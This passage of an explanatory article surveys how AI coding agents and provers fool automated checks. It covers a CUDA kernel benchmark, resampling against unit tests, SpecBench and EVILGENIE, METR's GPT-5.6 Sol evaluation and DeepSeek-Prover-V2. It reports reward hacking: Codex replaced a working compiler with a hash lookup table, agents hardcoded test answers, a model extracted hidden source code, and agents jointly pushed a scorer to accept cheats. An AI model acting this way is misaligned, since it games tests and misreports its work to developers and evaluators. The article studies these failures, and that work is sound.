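The models can still write some fast kernels despite the fall to 0.88. GPT-5.5 beat the corrected baseline on 53% of tasks. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment in a 16-bit format, for which PyTorch uses the fast circuits by default, its kernels for chained operations averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed. The 0.88 also depends on how strictly the harness checks correctness, because the average includes only the tasks a model got right. Making the tolerance ten times tighter raises GPT-5.5's average on single operations from 0.90 to 1.25, because it excludes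 many of the model's slower kernels, whose small rounding errors Zhang and colleagues consider normal.

Not every failure on the hidden tests is an exploit, either. On 35 of the 250 tasks, at least one model's kernel passed the standard check and failed a hidden one. Some of these kernels took shortcuts like the ReLU kernel's. Others had ordinary numerical bugs, such as a variance formula that works for numbers between 0 and 1 but loses accuracy when they are three times larger.

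### What the audit found among the survivors

After the corrections, 453 winning kernels still beat PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, check each one's code for exploits. Both models flagged the same six kernels. Although the paper's appendix at one point calls all six confirmed hacks, the researchers reclassified two as legitimate after manual review. Those two had a fixed loop length that matched the task's dimensions, which is standard practice in CUDA. That leaves four exploits, or 0.9% of the 453 kernels.

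Even the four are open to argument:

- A kernel for the hinge loss, a measure of prediction error, matches each target with the wrong axis of the table. The result is an average over about a billion random entries, so it comes out nearly the same. This looks like an indexing mistake, since the correct index would take no more work.
- A kernel for running products stops as soon as the product has shrunk to exactly zero. That gives the right answer for any finite inputs, but it saves a lot of time only when the numbers are small, as they were in the test.
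- An image-feature kernel replaces its last normalization step with a constant, which is wrong if one of the groups it normalizes is empty.
- A kernel for a recurrent network starts from zeros instead of random numbers. The reference program draws new random numbers each time, so it has no single right answer, and the gain was only 2%.

The researchers removed the test inputs from the prompts for these four tasks and generated new kernels, and none of the exploits recurred. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

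The audit may also have missed some false positives. Claude alone flagged another eight kernels, which Zhang and colleagues say use incorrect algebra whose results happen to fall within the tolerance. The evaluator still accepted incorrect programs, though this isn't reward hacking. Adding these eight to the four gives 12 of 453, or 2.6%.

### The hardware-limit check

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends comparing a kernel's measured time with the shortest time possible on that hardware. This check needs no judge or extra tests, so it takes much less work.

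Take the multiplication of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100. Each of the 4,096² entries in the answer needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, so the arithmetic comes to

2 × 4,096³ ≈ 137 billion operations.

The GPU can do at most about 990 trillion of these operations per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 137 billion / 990 trillion ≈ 0.00014 seconds, or 0.14 milliseconds. The GPU also has to read two matrices and write one, about 100 MB in total. At 3.35 trillion bytes per second, that takes at least 0.03 milliseconds. Arithmetic and data transfer can overlap, so the limit is the larger of the two times. If the harness reports less than 0.14 milliseconds, something is wrong. The estimate assumes a perfectly efficient GPU and no launch overhead, so even a time close to the limit should be checked.

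The check catches exploits that skip or hide nearly all the work. A kernel that uses the memory exploit takes only as long as its launch, perhaps 0.02 milliseconds. That is far below the limit, and so is the measured time of a matrix multiplication hidden in another stream. The check also catches the ReLU shortcut. The ReLU input holds 1.6 billion 32-bit numbers, and the H200 GPU that Zhang and colleagues used needs at least 2.7 milliseconds to read them all and write the result. A kernel that did all this work could be 374 times faster than PyTorch only if PyTorch took at least a second.

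The larger inputs in *KernelBench v0.1* make the check more useful. When a kernel that does the required computation takes only a few microseconds, launching it accounts for much of the measured time, so an empty kernel is not noticeably faster.

The check misses any exploit that leaves the time believable. It would pass an altered timer that reports 0.2 milliseconds, or a kernel that skips a tenth of the work. Even large false speedups can pass, because ordinary code can be far slower than the hardware limit. Lin and colleagues note that a kernel can be 10 times faster than PyTorch and still take more than 10 times as long as the limit. The check also can't detect a slow baseline, since a kernel that benefits from TF32 still runs at a possible speed. It also misses a kernel that does a 32-bit task in 16-bit numbers if the limit was calculated from the GPU's 16-bit speed.

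It can also raise a false alarm. In the diagonal multiplication task, the reference program does unnecessary work, so a legitimate kernel for matrices of this size could finish in as little as 0.02 milliseconds, well under the 0.14 that the full multiplication requires. Nvidia's benchmark computes a hardware limit for every task and flags any faster time for inspection, but it can raise the same false alarm because it calculates the limit only from the dimensions of the inputs, not their values. A person still has to check whether a flagged kernel skipped any work that the task required.

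## Resampling code until it passes unit tests

Kernel searches rank candidates by speed, so one that only appears fast can win. Searches for ordinary code often use the first-pass rule instead, drawing programs from a model until one passes the unit tests. An exploit then has no special advantage over a correct program, but the search can still return a wrong program that passes the tests.

This kind of repeated sampling, called *resampling*, once looked like a cheap way to make weak models perform like strong ones. Brown and colleagues tried it on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real GitHub issues that a model must fix by editing the project's code. With one attempt per issue, their model solved 15.9% of the issues. With 250 attempts it solved 56%, while the best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%. But the researchers used the same tests to select solutions and to grade them.

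### A second set of tests as the judge

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used HumanEval and MBPP, another collection of simple Python exercises. Both have extended versions, HumanEval+ (the larger suite that Liu and colleagues built) and MBPP+. The search accepted programs that passed the original tests, and the extended suites served as held-out tests. An accepted program that failed the extended tests was a false positive.

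The models ranged from early code generators such as CodeGen to GPT-4o. Each generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. Command Light, a weak model from Cohere, generated 1,000 per HumanEval task because fewer attempts left too many tasks without a passing program.

The extended suites have bugs too. On 28 MBPP tasks, every program from every model that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, mainly because a comparison function crashed on large numbers. Stroebl and colleagues dropped these tasks. They also dropped 29 other MBPP tasks and 14 HumanEval tasks on which some programs passed the added tests but failed the original ones. That left 321 MBPP tasks and 150 HumanEval tasks. They assumed that any program that passed all the tests was correct. If some of those programs are wrong, the actual shares of false passes are higher than reported.

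### What unlimited attempts can achieve

Suppose that on a given task, each new candidate has probability s of passing the tests and probability a of both passing and being correct. After N attempts, the chance that the search has returned a correct program is

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The formula comes from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026). The first factor is the fraction of passing programs that are correct, which more attempts don't change. The second is the chance that at least one of N programs passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. In the earlier example with 30 correct programs and 10 false positives per 1,000 candidates, a is 3% and s is 4%. The chance of a correct result is 25% with ten attempts and 74% with a hundred, and it never exceeds 75%.

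Stroebl and colleagues estimated this ceiling for each model, averaged over the tasks. Weaker models had lower ceilings, meaning a larger share of their accepted programs was wrong. The relationship was nearly linear and held across several model families. Some weaker models had ceilings below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so they could not match GPT-4o however many programs they wrote.

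Much of the effect comes from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, more than 10% of the accepted programs were wrong, and the gap between weak and strong models was wider on these tasks. The ceilings of the weakest models are also less certain than the rest, because a ceiling can't be estimated for a task if no program passes, and Command Light still had many such tasks after 1,000 attempts.

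"False-positive rate" can also mean the chance that a wrong program passes the tests, which rises with a model's strength. Iyengar calculated it from the HumanEval samples that Stroebl and colleagues had released and got 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o. Presumably a strong model's mistakes are subtler. The share of passing programs that are wrong still falls, because a strong model writes fewer wrong programs. Suppose the weak model gets 100 of 1,000 programs right and the strong one 880 (invented figures). About 14 of the weak model's 900 wrong programs pass, so 12% of its passing programs are wrong. About 37 of the strong model's 120 wrong programs pass, so 4% of its passing programs are wrong.

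### A wrong program that passes

One HumanEval task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B wrote this:

```python
def get_positive(l: list):
    return [int(item) for item in l if item > 0]
```

The second line keeps every item greater than zero but wrongly converts it to a whole number with `int`. Given [0.5, −4, 2.7], the function should return [0.5, 2.7], but it returns [0, 2], and 0 isn't positive. The original tests contain only whole numbers, which `int` leaves unchanged, so the program passes them all. HumanEval+ includes decimals and catches the error.

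This looks like a plain mistake. The conversion did nothing to help the program pass, and without it the program would have passed the same tests and been correct. Nor did the model get any feedback from the tests, since the search drew each program independently. GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel, which returned its input untouched because all the test inputs were positive, is a much better candidate for a trick. (Agents that can see the tests while they work have more opportunity to exploit them, which is what SpecBench, a benchmark covered in the next section, examines.)

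Stroebl and colleagues inspected ten randomly chosen false positives by hand and found mostly logical errors and mishandled edge cases. One program sorts number words such as "three" and "one" but keeps only one copy of a word that occurs twice. Another should split a string into characters but drops everything except the letters. They write that weak models tend to produce fragile solutions that "exploit the limitations of the unit tests", but in these examples the programs had errors that the tests happened not to cover.

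It is debatable whether some of these programs are wrong. One gives the right output but builds a long string so slowly that it exceeds the extended suite's time limit. Another, written by GPT-3.5, was meant to find all words of at least four characters. It splits the text at spaces, so it returns "long." with the full stop, while the extended test requires "long". HumanEval and MBPP tasks often don't specify how to handle edge cases. Stroebl and colleagues expect this ambiguity to affect weak and strong models about equally, but they did not check.

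The false positives were also less readable than correct programs. They less often met the prompt's requirements for a particular naming style, a line-length limit or a comment on every line. Low readability is therefore a weak sign that a program is wrong, but checking for it would be a poor substitute for more tests.

### When another attempt does more harm than good

A wrong program can be much worse than no program, because someone may install it, but the ceiling treats it as no worse. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave each correct result a reward of 1 and each false positive a penalty of c, with 0 if nothing passed within K attempts. They shuffled each task's 200 HumanEval samples 1,000 times and calculated the average reward for every K up to 200. They subtracted nothing for the number of attempts.

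When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. At a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

Extra attempts can lower the reward because the false-positive rate rises with the number of attempts. For a single task it would stay constant, but across a benchmark the easy tasks drop out early and leave the hard ones, where false positives are more likely (a later section gives the derivation). If w is the share of wrong programs among those that the next attempt would get accepted, the attempt is worth making only while

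1 − w > c × w, or equivalently w < 1 / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 1, the search should stop when w reaches 50%. With a penalty of 4, it should stop at 20%.

A simplified model in the paper's appendix, with values taken from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, shows how quickly w can reach that level. Llama solves 58% of the tasks with probability 0.87 per attempt and the rest with probability 0.13, and the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. This makes w 16% on the first attempt, 42% on the second and 58% on the third. A user who sets the penalty at 1 should therefore stop after two attempts, and one who sets it at 4 should stop after the first. At a penalty of 10, almost all the models in the paper are better left unused.

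The right penalty depends on the application, and Stroebl and colleagues don't estimate it for any real one. If a wrong program does no more harm than a missing one, the penalty is zero and extra attempts can't reduce the reward. For security-critical code, the penalty could be far above 4.

The best number of attempts also depends on the model, for reasons nobody has explained. The false-positive rate rises steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command families, so those models can use many more attempts when the penalty is low. Anyone applying the "five or fewer" result to a different model would have to measure that model first.

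### Flaky tests and rejected solutions

The experiment assumes that the tests give a program the same result every time and never reject a correct one. Brown and colleagues found that neither assumption holds for two popular benchmarks.

On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had flaky tests, which can pass on one run and fail on another with the same code. Two of these problems involve Python sets, which have no fixed order. The reference solutions sort the items, but some of the model's programs don't, so they pass only when the items happen to come out in the expected order. The ChatGPT program in the common-elements task had the same bug. Resampling makes flakiness a bigger problem because each attempt is another chance for a wrong program to pass. If each wrong program has a one-in-ten chance of passing, there is an 88% chance that at least one of twenty will pass. Brown and colleagues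 got similar results when they removed the flaky problems, so flakiness doesn't explain the rise to 56%. However, removing those problems doesn't exclude wrong programs that pass every time.

In CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the tests reject some correct programs. Brown and colleagues ran the solutions that the dataset lists as correct, and at least one failed on 35 of the 122 problems with Python solutions. Some problems allow several right answers, but the tests accept only one. Other tests use invalid inputs, such as a zero where the problem description specifies a positive number, because a program generated these tests by altering existing ones.

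Such *false negatives* raise the share of accepted programs that are wrong when the tests also let wrong programs through. If the tests in the earlier example rejected half of the 30 correct programs, the search would accept 15 correct programs and 10 wrong ones, and the ceiling would fall from 75% to 60%. With a proof checker that never accepts a wrong proof, false negatives would be harmless because the search could try again.

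False negatives may be more common than false positives. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for coding agents, reports that an audit of the benchmark's evaluators found 28 defects. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model. The count may understate false positives, though, because unexpected failures lead people to check the evaluator more often than unexpected passes do.

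### Tests written by models

Stroebl and colleagues used models that are now old, tasks that take a few lines of code, and tests written by people. The source of the tests matters most for practical use, because a programmer with a new task rarely has a finished test suite. They left open what happens when a model writes the tests.

*Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives part of the answer. A model wrote 64 programs for each task, and the search used model-written tests to choose one. The researchers then checked that program with hidden tests. The table shows results for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder. LiveCodeBench is a collection of newer programming problems.

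| Benchmark | Model | One attempt correct | Chosen program correct | At least one of 64 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 7B | 78.0% | 82.1% | 94.5% |
| HumanEval+ | 32B | 83.7% | 85.8% | 90.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 7B | 52.1% | 75.7% | 88.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 32B | 74.5% | 86.4% | 91.2% |

On HumanEval+, the small model wrote at least one correct program for 94.5% of the tasks, but selecting by test results gave a wrong one on 12.4% of them. Even with 64 attempts, its accuracy was just below the large model's with a single attempt, much as Stroebl and colleagues would predict.

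On LiveCodeBench, however, the small model with 64 attempts did about as well as the large model with one, or slightly better. This is consistent with the ceiling argument, since a weak model can catch up unless the strong model's first attempt is more accurate than the weak model's accepted programs. Strong models solve most HumanEval tasks on the first attempt but far fewer harder problems, so the accuracy a weak model must match is much lower there. The LiveCodeBench result should be read with some caution, because *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) finds that the benchmark's hidden tests can also miss errors and that they overestimate the quality of model-written solutions.

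*Verification Trap* mainly examines what happens when the programs and the tests share a misconception. It adds one misleading sentence to each task description, such as one implying that the input lists are sorted, and leaves the task and the hidden tests unchanged. The accuracy of the chosen program fell in all eleven combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.8 percentage points. The models wrote worse programs and also fewer tests that could expose the error. The share of tests with an input that contradicted the false sentence fell by 9.6 points for the 7B model and by 18.9 points for the 32B model.

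Writing more tests hardly helped, because the new ones tended to miss the same errors. For the small model on HumanEval+, extra tests raised accuracy from 77.0% to 78.0%, while a separate check designed to ignore the false premise raised it to 81.8%. The misleading sentences are artificial, but a model that misreads an ordinary task could make the same mistake in both its program and its tests.

Model-written tests can also be wrong. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that for four models from 2025, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, roughly 14–22% of the tests asserted behaviour that the model had made up. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), 623 of 14,320 generated-test entries (4.4%) failed because they expected the wrong output. Line *coverage*, the fraction of a program's lines that the tests run, doesn't reveal these errors, because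 a line counts as covered even if the test then fails. In a search, a test with a wrong expected answer rejects correct programs and accepts any program that makes the same mistake as the test.

### Where more attempts still help

Resampling can still help. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs for CodeContests problems, using each problem's public tests to accept programs and the full set of tests to check whether they were correct. On most problems, no wrong program passed the public tests. The share of problems solved rose from 2.9% to 15.3% as the compute budget grew from the equivalent of 4 samples from an 8-billion-parameter model to 256, and was still rising at the largest budget. This analysis doesn't penalise wrong answers, so it can't show when a cautious user should stop resampling.

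On larger software projects, *R2E-Gym* (2025) finds that software agents do better with more attempts, whether the system picks the winner by running generated tests or by using a trained model that doesn't run the code. Combining the two works best. But passing a project's own tests is weak evidence that a change is correct. For *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), researchers replaced 212 human-written changes in open-source projects with model-written ones and inspected the results by hand. GPT-4o's code passed the test suite in 124 cases, more than any other model's, but the inspection showed that code could pass and still be wrong. The incorrect submissions included empty patches, in which the model had changed nothing.

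There is little evidence on newer models. The HumanEval and CodeContests samples that Iyengar reused come from datasets released in 2024, and the models in *Verification Trap* are from GPT-4o-mini's generation or earlier. On tasks as short as HumanEval's, current models may make so few mistakes that resampling hardly matters. If so, researchers would have to study resampling on tasks that current models often fail, for which complete tests are harder to write.

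## Coding agents that pass visible tests and fail hidden ones

The resampling experiments on HumanEval used programs a few lines long and gave the model no feedback from the tests. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can build whole programs. They run the tests as they work and keep editing until all of them pass. Developers rarely read tens of thousands of lines of generated code, so the test results may be their only evidence that a program works.

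Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how misleading that evidence can be. Their benchmark has 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser, whose reference solution has about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel with about 110,000. For each task the agent receives a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests, 59 on average, that mostly check one feature each. The held-out tests, 93 on average, combine the features. The specification requires these combinations to work, and each reference solution passes both sets of tests. The benchmark's measure is

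gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

One task is to build a database that understands SQL, the standard language for querying tables. The visible tests separately check the commands that choose columns (SELECT), match rows from two tables (JOIN), collect rows into groups (GROUP BY) and filter the groups (HAVING). A held-out test can use all four, as in this query for departments with more than ten employees:

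```sql
SELECT departments.name, COUNT(*)
FROM employees
JOIN departments ON employees.dept_id = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.name
HAVING COUNT(*) > 10;
```

Agents often wrote a separate handler for each command. One database built this way passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. Its GROUP BY code couldn't find columns that JOIN had brought in from the second table, so it failed on queries that combined the two.

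### Gaps that grow with program size

Zhao and colleagues ran Codex (with GPT-5.2-Codex), Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.6) and the open-source agent OpenCode (with models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro) about 2,000 times in total. Visible scores were close to perfect in most settings, but held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code scored roughly 43 to 48 points lower on held-out tests than on visible ones, depending on the search strategy. The gap was smaller for stronger models but remained even for the strongest.

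The largest gap was 21 points on tasks with a reference solution under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks with one above 25,000 lines. If Claude Code's gaps of 43 to 48 points are averages over all 30 tasks, its gap on the 21 tasks with reference solutions of at least 10,000 lines must have averaged more than 50 points.

The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grows by about 27 points (28 in the abstract) for every tenfold increase in code size, or about 8 points per doubling. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

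Size may not be the direct cause either. The short tasks average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of reference code, and the long ones average 54 for 45,600 lines, so the number of visible tests per thousand lines falls from about ten to just over one. The gap might grow less if developers kept adding tests as a program grew, although the number of possible feature combinations would still grow faster than the number of features.

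### A compiler that looked up its answers

In another task, Codex had to write a compiler for the programming language C. It found a way to pass the visible tests without compiling anything. It ran the test programs through GCC, a real compiler already installed on the machine, and recorded what each one printed. It then wrote a 2,900-line fake compiler around a table of these outputs. Given a program, the fake compiler computes a hash (a short fingerprint of the program's text), looks it up in the table, and produces code that prints the stored output.

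The lookup table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search replaced the compiler with the table because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

Unlike the SQL failure, this was clearly an exploit, because a table of stored outputs is useless for any program outside the test set. It also shows that selecting by visible scores can do harm, since without those scores a user would have had no reason to prefer the table to a compiler that partly worked.

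### Does more search widen the gap?

The compiler came from a run with AIDE, one of three search strategies in the experiment. AIDE builds a tree of versions. At each step it either starts a new draft or asks the agent to debug or improve the most promising version. The second strategy, Linear, revises one program step by step and returns the last version. The third, Autoresearch, also works step by step but returns the version with the best score on the visible tests.

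*SpecBench* lists Weco AI as the affiliation of all four of its authors, three of whom also co-wrote the paper that introduced AIDE. This gives them an interest in how AIDE performs, but the results don't consistently favour it. With Codex, AIDE had the highest held-out score and Autoresearch had the largest gap. With OpenCode, AIDE had the largest gap. With Claude Code, the choice of strategy made little difference.

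Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap at every step to test whether longer searches make hacking worse. They report the 90th percentile and the average of the middle half of runs, which extreme runs can't distort.

- By agent, the middle-half gap for Codex and Claude Code started small and rose clearly late in the search. OpenCode had the largest gap for most of the search.
- By strategy, the middle-half gap rose under AIDE and Linear but stayed fairly flat under Autoresearch.
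- The 90th-percentile gap stayed high throughout and often grew.

More search therefore didn't remove the gap, and in several settings the gap widened. But a wider gap doesn't necessarily mean a worse program. A program that does nothing fails every test, so its gap is zero. In a hypothetical example, an early version passes 60% of the visible tests and 40% of the held-out ones, and a later version passes 100% and 60%. The gap doubles from 20 to 40 points, even though the later version is better on both sets. The fake compiler, by contrast, was a step backwards because its held-out score fell from 43% to zero. Plotting the held-out score at each step, rather than the gap, would distinguish these two situations.

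An earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, has a similar problem. Agents optimized GPU kernels for 43 tasks over 100 steps. The visible score was the speed of the kernel alone, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model that used the kernel. The gap between the share of tasks that improved on the visible score and the share that improved on the hidden score grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. The researchers describe this as hacking that compounds over time.

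Some of that growth would occur without hacking, because a kernel can count as a hack only once it is faster than the original in isolation, and finding such a kernel takes steps. The hidden measure can also miss real improvements. If an operation takes up 1% of training time, a legitimate kernel that runs it twice as fast speeds up training by only about 0.5%, which measurement noise could easily hide. Some kernels probably did exploit the visible score, for example by working only for a few input shapes, but exploits can't account for all 57.8 points.

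### Hacking or plain failure

Zhao and colleagues call the difference between an agent's pass rates on the visible and held-out tests the "reward hacking gap". They argue that a positive gap shows that the agent gamed the visible tests, because a program that meets the specification would pass both sets. But a positive gap shows only that the program doesn't meet the specification, and the agent may have tried to meet it and failed.

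Their own reading of the programs supports this objection. They found that deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. Far more often, the program missed edge cases, or its features worked alone but not together. The SQL database failed in this second way, which they say was not deliberate hacking. Weaker models produced more of these failures, as one would expect if the difficulty lay in designing a large program.

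There is still a case for using one term for both taking shortcuts and being unable to connect the features. An agent that stops when the visible tests pass has no reason to connect its SQL handlers, and selection by visible score favours a disconnected program over a better-designed one that fails a visible test. The developer also sees the same misleading result in either case. But an agent that takes shortcuts needs closer supervision or different incentives, while one that can't connect the features needs more skill or a smaller task.

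Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set and left the held-out tests unchanged. If agents failed to connect features only because no visible test required it, the gap between visible and held-out scores should have shrunk. On the SQL task it fell from 35 points to 9, which is about one of the 11 held-out tests. On the C compiler it grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed, which the researchers take as a sign that those combinations are hard to implement. Even the SQL result may not mean that agents connected features better, because harder visible tests can also shrink the gap by lowering the visible score.

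A second compiler shows that a gap can arise without any optimization against the visible tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote this 186,000-line C compiler for a separate project, under human supervision according to Zhao and colleagues. Nobody had developed it against SpecBench, but when Zhao and colleagues ran it on the benchmark, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points.

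Most of the failures involved invalid C programs, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The compiler should have rejected these programs but compiled them. Zhao and colleagues count the gap as reward hacking because the project had relied on a different test suite, which checks only valid programs. The gap seems better described as a missing feature. Of the 299 held-out tests for this task, 61 check that the compiler rejects bad code, so a compiler that compiled every valid program correctly but never reported an error would have a gap of about 20 points.

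### Reading the programs behind a gap

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), another benchmark, had people read the programs that agents wrote for 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. It made cheating easy by putting the test cases and the script that runs them in the agent's own folder, where the agent could read or edit them. The researchers held back up to ten test cases per problem.

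Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI together wrote 14 programs that passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. On inspection, 7 were reward hacks, most of which hardcoded answers. Another 4 were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case, and 3 were *heuristic solutions*, which exploit patterns in the tests without solving the general problem. One heuristic solution from the benchmark computes the answer for inputs up to 3 and prints 0 for anything larger.

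The held-out tests also missed some bad programs. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every test, visible and held-out, because LiveCodeBench's test cases for that problem were poorly distributed. Some attempts at hardcoding failed even the visible tests. A language-model judge that read the problem and the final code did better. As the judge, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known hacks on problems with clear instructions. However, the sample contained very few hacks, and short contest programs are much easier to judge than an operating-system kernel.

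### When the tests reject correct answers

The held-out tests exposed seven hacks. Five of them were on a set of nine "ambiguous" problems, whose tests reject some correct answers or contradict the instructions. One of these problems asks for a pair of whole numbers that meets certain conditions. When the input is 1, any pair (A, 1) with a positive A is correct, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). The first number looks like a date, and no algorithm could derive it from the problem. An agent can pass only by copying the answer from the test file or changing the test.

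Gabor and colleagues found far more hardcoded answers on these problems:

| Agent | Hardcoded, 145 unambiguous problems | Hardcoded, 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) | 0% | 22.2% |

The percentages are very uncertain because they are based on only nine problems. Codex's 44.4% is 4 out of 9, which is compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 79%. Even so, the difference from 1 in 145 is too large to be explained by chance.

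It is debatable whether all of these cases count as "hacking". If a program solves the problem correctly and adds one special case to satisfy a faulty test, the user loses little. Gabor and colleagues accept that such behaviour could be reasonable, and that on a real project the developer may want the test corrected.

In a search, though, almost all the programs that passed the test on the pair problem would be copied answers, no matter how many programs the agent wrote.

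The agents in this experiment used models from 2025. Newer models still cheat, at widely varying rates. CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tracks shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports cheating rates on the benchmark of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 78% for Grok.

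### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Held-out tests protect against exploits only if the agent can't access them. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was about to be released. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In August, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research had found that OpenAI agents worked together for days on getting a scorer to accept cheats.

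METR was trying to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated:

- Counting them as failures, METR's usual practice, gives about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Discarding them gives about 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work.
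- Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

When a model cheats on a run, the run doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure may therefore understate the model's ability, and counting it as a success may overstate it. Discarding such runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting measurements robust.

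Estimates above 16 hours would have been shaky even without cheating, because only 5 of the test suite's 228 tasks were designed to take that long or longer, according to The Decoder. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has since added tasks that take people far longer.

The model's detected cheating rate was the highest METR had seen for a public model with the same agent software. In January, METR (2026) had already changed or removed tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to hack. The rate may not reflect the model alone, since METR believes prompts and the exact wording of tasks also affect how often a model cheats.

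METR based its judgment of GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing systems. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

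## DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the theorems Lean never recorded

A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof, which should leave a search far less to exploit than a test suite does. In spring 2025, though, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published proofs that its models had never completed. DeepSeek's scripts had counted the lack of an error message as success, even though the bad proofs never reached Lean's proof kernel.

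### From proof script to recorded theorem

A Lean user states a theorem and then writes a proof script, a list of instructions called *tactics*. One tactic might rewrite an equation, and another might look for a suitable inequality. Lean *elaborates* the script by running the tactics to assemble a complete logical proof, which it passes to the kernel. If the kernel accepts the proof, Lean records the theorem in its *environment*, the collection of definitions and theorems that later proofs can use.

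Lean lets people leave a gap in a proof and come back to it by writing `sorry`, a placeholder that stands in for a proof of anything. Lean still records a theorem whose proof contains `sorry`, but it prints a warning and marks the theorem as depending on an extra axiom. An automatic evaluator therefore has to check for warnings as well as errors, because a "proof" consisting only of `sorry` doesn't cause an error.

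The tactic `apply?` can also leave a gap in a proof. It searches Lean's library for theorems that might finish the current step and prints them as suggestions. If none finishes the step, `apply?` inserts a placeholder so that the user can keep working. The user should then replace `apply?` with a real argument.

### DeepSeek's search

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., 2025) describes two models that write whole Lean proofs, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. Lean was the evaluator in both training and testing. In a stage called *expert iteration*, the current model attempted problems that earlier rounds had not solved, and every proof that Lean accepted went into the training data for the next round. In a later reinforcement learning stage, each step drew 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 problems and gave a reward of 1 to those that passed and 0 to the rest.

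For the final scores, a problem counted as solved if any of its candidates passed. On miniF2F, a set of school competition problems, Ren and colleagues drew up to 8,192 candidates per problem, or about 2 million for the 244 problems in the test half. On PutnamBench, which comes from a university competition, they ran 649 of the 658 problems and drew up to 1,024 candidates for each, or about 665,000 for each model and prompting mode. The large model solved 88.9% of the miniF2F test problems and 49 PutnamBench problems, the latter far more than any earlier system.

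Unexpectedly, the small model solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the large one had missed, which raised the combined total to 62. Ren and colleagues attributed this to a technique the small model had learned, involving the functions `Cardinal.toNat` and `Cardinal.natCast_inj`. They described it under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning" and printed two of the proofs in an appendix.

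On 1 May 2025, Wang Jingting pointed out in *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat server, that both printed proofs relied on `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing else of substance.

### A proof that assumes its conclusion

One of the two concerns a table with n rows and n columns in which every entry is 1 or −1. Any two different rows are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products gives zero. The problem is to show that if some a rows and b columns meet only in 1s, then ab ≤ n.

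The model's proof comes down to one line:

a × b = toNat(a × b) ≤ toNat(n) = n

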